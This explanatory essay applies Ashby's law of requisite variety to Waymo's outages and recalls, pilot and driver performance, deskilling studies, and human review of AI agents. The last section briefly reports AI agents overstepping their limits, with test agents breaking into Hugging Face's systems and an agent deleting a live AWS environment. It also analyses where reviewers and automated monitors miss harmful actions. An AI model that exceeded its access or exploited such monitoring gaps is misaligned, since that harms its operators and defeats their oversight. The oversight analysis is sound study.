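On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went out across the city, and Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars blocked streets. Some stopped at the dark lights and stayed there with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of the intersection, and drivers had to swerve around them.

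Waymo had prepared its cars to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But the cars sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had set up these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

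As the outage went on and city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo suspended its service. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. Afterwards it began updating the software in all its cars to give them information about regional outages, so that they cross intersections more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and firefighters.

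The problem was probably the uneven arrival of requests, not the total amount of work. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken 30 seconds of an assistant's time, the total would have been about 58 hours, which 70 assistants could finish in 50 minutes. (Waymo gave the figure of 70 two months later, and those assistants serve other cities too.) But 70 assistants can answer only 140 such requests a minute. If 200 a minute arrive for ten minutes, 600 cars are left waiting, and the last of them waits more than four minutes. On a busy street, that is long enough to block traffic well behind the car.

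Waymo had therefore planned for a single car meeting a dark signal, but its arrangements failed when hundreds of signals went dark together. As with Ashby's railway signalman, the disturbance was a whole pattern, here of dark signals and waiting cars. A response that works for each car separately can fail for many at once if they all rely on the same few people.

Waymo could have worked out in advance, or rehearsed in simulation, what would happen if a third of San Francisco's traffic signals failed. It knew how many cars it had in the city, how often they asked for confirmation at dark signals, and how quickly its staff answered. Earthquakes are also an obvious reason to plan for widespread power cuts there. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman told Reuters, in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). He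 and Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can deal with large-scale failures.

The case also fits the design argument awkwardly because the people who were supposed to handle what the software could not became the bottleneck. Waymo's remedy makes the cars less dependent on these assistants, but if the assistants sometimes stopped a car from crossing when it shouldn't, the cars may now make some of those mistakes. Waymo has not published how often a confirmation check changed what a car did. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available taxis when necessary, which would limit a backlog without removing the check.

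### Gaps found on the road

When an American company finds a safety defect in its cars' software, it files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The company usually fixes the defect by sending new software to every affected car. Waymo's recalls show how quickly it can fix a defect across its fleet and how well the fixes last.

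| Gap | First known event | Change across the fleet | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | New software by 17 November 2025 | More incidents |
| Entering flooded fast roads | 20 April 2026 | Restrictions from the same day | Final remedy still in development in May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | New software by 29 June 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November |
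| Moving off against a police officer's signal | 8 May 2026 | New software by 6 November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

A software update in August 2025 caused the school-bus gap, according to Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and corrected it in all 3,067 cars by mid-November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

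The cars were already capable of the correct response, which was to stay where they were, but the update triggered the wrong one. This case is therefore better evidence for Koopman's warning that new software may invalidate earlier experience than for the claim that conditions exceed a controller's range of responses.

The correction may not have worked. NHTSA began investigating this in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The school district in Austin, Texas, had earlier complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Government Technology. At least one failure involved a different cause, so correcting the first would not be enough to end the behaviour. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school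 bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It had enough information to stop, but its software only slowed it down, and it drove into the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's interim remedy, which was to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain within a day, so the cars would meet the condition less often, but it did not give them a better response to it.

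Construction zones have been the most persistent problem. Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed in late June.

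Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a recall for all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers reported that it was still working on a remedy at the end of November. The company knew of no collisions or injuries from these events, so a record of crashes alone would not have included them.

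The five events in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another are also consistent with cars running the same software and therefore failing in the same conditions. Each car would have made the same mistake on its own, whereas human drivers sometimes enter a closed lane because they are following each other.

The recall about police signals followed a crash, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes using details from Waymo's filing. The car stopped when an officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car again had the right response available, but its software stopped treating the officer's instruction as valid once the officer was out of view. Waymo finished updating the fleet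 on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

School buses, floods, roadworks and police officers are all familiar to a learner driver, so these recalls are poor evidence that nobody could have listed the conditions. They are still good evidence that a widely trained system can handle ordinary conditions badly. Recalls are also a biased sample, because they are likely to follow mistakes that happen repeatedly, break a clear rule and appear on video. Strange events that happen only once matter most to the design argument, but they may leave no public trace.

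### How to tell whether the gaps are shrinking

Requests for help can fall even if residual variety is not shrinking. They fall when the software learns to handle more conditions, but also when engineers set the cars to request help less often, as Waymo did after the power cut, or when a company keeps its cars out of difficult places. To separate these explanations, a company would have to publish three figures for the same roads and weather over several years: how often an assistant's answer changed a car's plan, how often a car stopped and could not continue, and how often it did something unsafe or illegal without requesting help. If all three fell together, the cars would be covering more conditions. The company would have to report figures for new cities and for freeways separately, because expansion can raise the overall rate while the old service improves.

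A large fleet can test a single fix fairly quickly. According to NHTSA, Waymo drove about 2 million miles a week in autumn 2025. That is about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known school-bus event and the end of the update. Twelve citations over that distance is a rate of 0.75 per million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fix had cut this rate to a tenth, the company would need to drive about 40 million miles without a citation. At 4 million miles a week, that would take ten weeks, provided that schools are open and the buses have cameras.

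It would take much longer to measure how often cars meet new kinds of events. The useful figure is the missing mass, the chance that the next event is of a new kind, but no company publishes the event log needed to estimate it. If the frequency of the *k*th most common kind is proportional to *k*⁻², cutting the missing mass tenfold takes a hundred times as much experience. Starting from 170 million miles, Waymo would need 17 billion, which would take about 80 years at 4 million miles a week, or about eight with a fleet ten times as large. If frequencies fall off faster, as *k*⁻³, the same cut would take about 25 years at the present rate.

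A car that treats a new kind of event like a familiar one will do better than these times suggest. The company could also use the log to measure this, by recording every event of a new kind, including those the car handled without help, and publishing the share it handled well. A rising share would mean that the cars were getting better at handling conditions they had never met, even if new kinds kept appearing at the same rate.

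## Whether people can supply the missing responses

Ashby's law limits people as much as machines. In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), the American organisational psychologist Karl Weick used it to argue that accidents happen because the people who run complex systems are not complex enough to sense and anticipate the problems those systems produce. They have less variety than the system requires, so they miss information, diagnose only part of the problem and choose remedies that can make it worse. Resilience engineers cite the same law to argue for relying on operators.

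Weick wanted organisations to increase the variety in their people. According to *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a summary of his article on the patient safety site PSNet, he recommended better communication between individuals and more delegation of responsibility. In *Sense and Reliability* (2003), an interview, he challenges executives to complicate themselves, whereas most management writers tell them to simplify.

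Adding people helps only if they know different things and communicate. Suppose that each member of a crew of five can recognise 30 of 100 possible faults. If they all learned from the same manual, the whole crew can still recognise only those 30. If their knowledge overlaps only by chance, they can recognise about 83 between them. But the crew gains the other 53 only if the person who recognises the fault speaks up and the others listen.

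Weick's argument, like the strong form of Ashby's law, doesn't account for cases where one response handles many conditions. So the law can't establish whether operators have enough variety, which has to be judged from how they perform.

### How often pilots step in

The best-known evidence that people cope comes from airline pilots. A working group sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, made 29 findings and 18 recommendations in its report on automation in modern cockpits (PARC/CAST, 2013). The group's 34 members drew on accidents, incidents and normal flights around the world, and interviewed manufacturers, operators and training organisations, according to NBAA (2014), a trade association for business aviation.

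The group's most quoted figure is that pilots have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the pilots' union ALPA, attributes the figure to line audits, in which an observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights.

In a set of NASA slides, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook (2019) combined this figure with accident statistics. From 2007 to 2016, jets made 244 million departures worldwide and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80 percent of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots managed malfunctions on 20 percent of the other flights, they did so on about 48.8 million. ALPA describes this as more than 157,000 interventions for every human error that contributed to an accident.

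Holbrook calls the calculation a thought experiment. It shows that accident records leave out nearly everything pilots do, but not how many accidents pilots prevented, because many malfunctions would have done no harm if the pilots had ignored them. If one in a thousand malfunctions would have caused an accident without the pilots' intervention, pilots prevented about 48,800 accidents. If it was one in a million, they prevented only about 49, fewer than the 310 accidents that human error contributed to. The break-even point is one in 157,000, and Holbrook does not estimate the true share. Anyone who wants to replace pilots would also need to know how many of these malfunctions a machine could manage and what new errors it would make.

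The inputs are also rough. The 80 percent is the top of a range of 70 to 80 percent, and comes from a study that covered military as well as civil aviation. The 20 percent comes from one working group's report, but people repeat it so often that it can look as if many researchers have confirmed it. For instance, *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) attributes it to "studies".

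More importantly, the figure does not separate malfunctions that had a checklist from those that forced pilots to improvise. When a pilot follows a checklist, the designers have anticipated the problem and given the pilot the job of dealing with it. Such cases show that pilots are useful, but not that they can handle problems the designers missed.

In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) looked for improvisation more directly. They interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers about unexpected events, gave controllers a questionnaire, and searched flight records for signs of the strategies people had described. According to Holbrook's slides, 92 percent of the controllers reported showing resilience at least once a day, and 75 percent reported making decisions at least once a week that the written procedures did not specify.

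These are people's ratings of their own work. The questionnaire also described the project's aim as documenting "safety successes". It defined resilience as an ability to keep operations going under unexpected conditions, and few professionals would tell NASA that they lacked that ability.

The flight records are more objective. The researchers took 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet on their approach. An algorithm learned which earlier states tended to lead to this, and the researchers then looked for flights that had been in such a state but had not ended up too fast. In one, the aircraft was descending steeply and gaining speed until the pilot slowed the descent. The researchers explain that pilots often trade height for speed on purpose, because they can lose speed quickly later by lowering the flaps and landing gear.

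The records show what the pilot did, but not why. They are also some evidence against the idea that only people can do this work, since an algorithm found the warning signs. Holbrook and colleagues write that understanding how people create safety is a basis for designing machines that do the same.

Their report also cites a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. Only 12.4 percent stayed within 300 feet of the published heights and one mile of the published route throughout their arrival. Pilots and controllers don't treat the published arrival as a complete description of the flight. Some deviations may have been necessary, for example to avoid a storm, but it was not possible to determine how many from the study.

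### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on three emergencies that they had to practise regularly: a stall, in which the wings lose lift, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when an emergency happened as it does in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots when it happened unexpectedly, as it might on a real flight.

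Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) found something similar in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They compared how 20 airline pilots recovered from an expected stall and a surprise one. Significantly more of the pilots had trouble following several parts of the standard recovery procedure when the stall was a surprise.

The pilots in both experiments already knew the right response. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *intrinsic variety*, which is what a system can do, from *effective variety*, which is what it will actually do. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard, but set never to run at full power, has more intrinsic than effective variety. So does a pilot who recovers from a stall in training but freezes when one happens over the sea at night.

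Chin and colleagues say that Ashby's law concerns effective variety, which must "meet the variety of the environment". Their statement leaves out buffering, as does the strong form of the law.

Both experiments were small and took place in simulators, where mistakes couldn't kill anyone. They also used emergencies that designers and trainers had already listed. They show that people can fail to handle a listed emergency when it takes an unfamiliar form. They didn't test how people handle emergencies that nobody has listed, though people would probably do no better.

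Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practise recognising emergencies and choosing responses, instead of only rehearsing responses they know are coming. OpenAI's engineers solved a similar problem with their robot hand by varying its training simulation. A pilot's skill evidently also depends on how varied the training was, so adaptable people and narrowly trained machines differ less sharply than resilience engineers suggest.

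Drivers usually have much less time than pilots. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a device or looking away from the road, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Times also varied more between drivers when the average was longer.

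The average takeover time of 2.7 seconds is shorter than the five seconds the car in the earlier example had before it reached a fog bank, but the slow drivers matter most. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about 7 percent of drivers need more than five seconds. Even a driver who takes over in time may choose the wrong action, since taking over means only that the driver has started to steer or brake. Practice within an experiment also made drivers faster, so someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for a year may well take longer than the average.

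### Whether automated help erodes skill

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators who seldom control a plant by hand lose practice. The FAA-sponsored group's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* lists the possible decline of pilots' knowledge and skills among its main themes. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that airline pilots were spending most of their time monitoring systems instead of flying by hand. If relying on a machine erodes the skills people need when it fails, they may be able to supply the missing responses when the machine is introduced but not a few years later.

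A much-discussed study of this effect concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use software that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. It compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

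| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4 percent |
| Afterwards, without the software | 648 | 22.4 percent |
| Afterwards, with the software | 734 | 25.3 percent |

The rate without the software fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and that tired doctors may have found less.

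The last row of the table supports this objection. The software is meant to help doctors find more, so if they had only lost some unaided skill, it should have made up for at least part of the loss and perhaps raised the rate above 28.4 percent. Instead, they found less with the software than they had found on their own before they had it. Something other than lost skill, such as workload or a change in the patients, probably contributed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. Chin and colleagues cite the study as a sign that doctors lost intrinsic variety, but that is only one possible explanation for these results.

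Randomised experiments can rule out differences in workload. Chin and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three, in which some people worked on fraction problems or reading passages with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On the fractions test, these people solved 57 percent of the problems after losing the assistant, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had it. Those who had lost it also gave up on more problems.

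This is good evidence that help can leave people worse off immediately after it disappears, which is also when an operator has to take over from a failed machine. It is weaker evidence that they lost a skill. The people without an assistant had spent the same time practising, so some of the difference may come from what they gained. The others' lower persistence may also have worn off by the next day. Chin and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Rani and colleagues, in which AI tools helped people spot misinformation in the short term, but after prolonged use people were significantly worse at it once the tools were gone.

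Whether people gain skills while working with AI seems to depend on how they use it. Randazzo and colleagues (2025) studied management consultants who worked with AI. Some gave the AI selected subtasks but made the judgments themselves, and they improved at their own profession. Others worked with it at every stage, testing and extending what it produced, and became better at using AI. A third group handed over both the analysis and the checking, and gained neither kind of skill. The consultants chose their own ways of working, so those who handed everything over may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

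An organisation can also lose the people who would supply the missing responses. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats, doing the work of 700 staff and resolving requests in under two minutes instead of eleven. The company cut back its hiring. According to Chin and colleagues, service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring people again. The average time per request had been a poor guide to which cases still needed people.

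Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and going back a step when results get worse. This is sensible, but it works only while the people who used to do the job are still employed and in practice. If a company waits for clear evidence from rare cases, those people may have left and be out of practice by the time it arrives.

### Supervising agents that act by themselves

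Companies now ask employees to supervise *AI agents*, programs in which a trained model carries out a series of actions, such as changing files, sending messages or placing orders. In Ashby's terms, each action is a possible disturbance for the supervisor to regulate. An agent may reduce the variety the company faces, for example by dealing with customers, but it also adds variety of its own.

Chin and colleagues also give examples from outside companies. Fake evidence takes little effort to produce with AI, but a court needs a lot of effort to check it. AI has also helped people write so many poor scientific papers that a large open archive now accepts computer science surveys and position papers only after peer review. In both cases, the people responsible for checking could handle any single item but not the number that arrived. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,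 published an investigation describing how agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that July.

Whether people can review every action an agent takes is partly a matter of arithmetic. The number of reviewers who must be at work at any time is the number of agents, multiplied by the actions each takes per minute, multiplied by the minutes a review takes. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, each of which takes one consequential action a minute, and that a person needs 30 seconds to review an action. Then

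30,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 15,000 reviewers.

To keep 15,000 people at their desks around the clock, seven days a week, the company would have to employ about 63,000 on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for breaks and holidays. If the agents became ten times as fast, it would need ten times as many people.

These reviewers have enough responses, since they mostly just have to approve an action or block it. But they don't have enough time to find out which is right, so channel capacity is the limit. Thirty seconds may be enough to check the amount of a refund, but probably not to work out what a change to a large program will do.

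The calculation assumes that somebody must check every action. Chin and colleagues argue that control doesn't always require this. A delivery company doesn't tell its drivers when to change gear, and a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. The shepherd can ignore most of what each sheep does because the flock's position is what matters and a stray is easy to bring back. The comparison fails when a single action does serious harm that nobody can undo.

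A person who looks at an action does not necessarily review it. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea advertised a tumbler with a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people thought the slogan, which a generative AI tool had allegedly helped to produce, mocked the country's democracy movement. A boycott followed, and the chief executive lost his job. According to Chin and colleagues, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, some without opening the attachments, and nobody raised the historical meaning. The slogan was reportedly added late and never submitted for approval.

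If seven reviewers each catch 80 percent of mistakes independently, about one mistake in 78,000 will get past all of them. The Starbucks reviewers presumably had the intrinsic variety to stop the campaign, since they only had to recognise a well-known date and object. But a reviewer who expects six colleagues to check has less reason to open the attachment, and none of them could have stopped a slogan that bypassed them. Effective variety may therefore grow much more slowly than the number of reviewers.

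### Reviewing fewer actions

The company with 30,000 agents could have people review a random sample of actions, restrict what agents may do without permission, or use software to choose which actions people review. The table compares these options. It assumes that one action in 10,000 is harmful (three a minute) and that 2 percent of actions fall outside the agents' permissions. It also assumes that the software flags 99 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones.

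| What people review | Actions per minute | Reviewers at any time | Harmful actions nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30,000 | 15,000 | None |
| A random 1 percent | 300 | 150 | 99 percent |
| Actions outside the permissions | 600 | 300 | Any that the permissions allow |
| Actions that software flags | About 303 | About 152 | 1 percent |

Sampling works best for mistakes that agents make repeatedly. Suppose one kind of mistake occurs once in every 100,000 actions. The 30,000 agents take 43.2 million actions a day, so they make this mistake about 432 times a day. A 1 percent sample will include about four of these, so reviewers who can recognise the mistake will usually find it on the first day. On average, agents will have made it about 100 times by then, which takes five and a half hours. The company can tolerate this if each mistake sends a customer the wrong form. But if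 an agent deletes the only copy of a database, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody will review the deletion, and even a reviewer who does will be too late unless the agent has to wait for approval.

Like a thermostat, sampling corrects errors after they appear, so it suits harm that builds up gradually. It also lets the company give reviewers more time for each sampled action. With 1,500 reviewers, a tenth of the number needed to check everything, they could spend five minutes on each one.

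Restricting agents' permissions reduces their variety, much as an operational design domain keeps a vehicle out of snow. Simple software can enforce a restriction without analyzing an agent's reasons for trying to break it. Chin and colleagues report that in December 2025 an agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt an environment at Amazon Web Services, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. By their account, the agent had inadvertently received the authority to do this. A rule that no agent may delete a live system without approval would have blocked the deletion.

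The restrictions have to cover combinations of actions as well as single ones. If each agent may refund up to $50 without approval, 30,000 agents with the same fault could pay out $1.5 million a minute, so the company also needs a limit on the total. Other combinations are harder to anticipate. An agent that may read customer records and send emails can leak the records, although each permission looks harmless on its own. With 20 permitted actions, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five, too many to check one by one. The company therefore again needs a bound, such as a rule that no customer data may leave its network.

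Rules that keep an agent aligned with the company's goals usually also make it less able to deal with unexpected events, which Chin and colleagues describe as a trade-off between variety and alignment. If the company uses learned agents because they can handle conditions nobody listed, strict permissions may remove the reason for using them. In the example, agents refer 600 actions a minute to people. If the company tightened the permissions until agents had to refer half their actions, it would need 7,500 reviewers.

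Automated review appears to do best in the table, but its figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Only about three of the 303 actions it flags each minute are harmful, so a reviewer who approves them all will be right 99 percent of the time and strongly tempted to stop looking. Chin and colleagues cite research on people's tendency to defer to machines. The software also misses 1 percent of harmful actions, or 43 a day.

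The software may miss many more if it runs on the same model as the agents, because copies of a model have the same gaps. Using a different supplier's model should help, but there are few major suppliers to choose from. According to 2025 figures quoted by Chin and colleagues, three companies accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of large language models through APIs.

Automated review also changes who supplies the missing responses. If software stops nearly all the harmful actions, another machine regulates most of the agents' errors, and people handle the small remainder that the software selects. People may still do essential work by setting the limits, investigating the cases that got through and shutting agents down. But this is a smaller role than the one implied by the claim that only people can bridge the gaps in technology.

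A company can measure how well its reviewers do this work by adding harmful actions to the stream they review, with safeguards that prevent any effect if a reviewer approves one. If reviewers stop 60 out of 100, the true rate at which they stop such actions is probably between 50 and 70 percent. The company should include kinds of actions the reviewers have never seen in training, for the same reason that Casner and colleagues gave pilots emergencies in unfamiliar forms. It should also repeat the test after the reviewers have spent a year approving almost everything.
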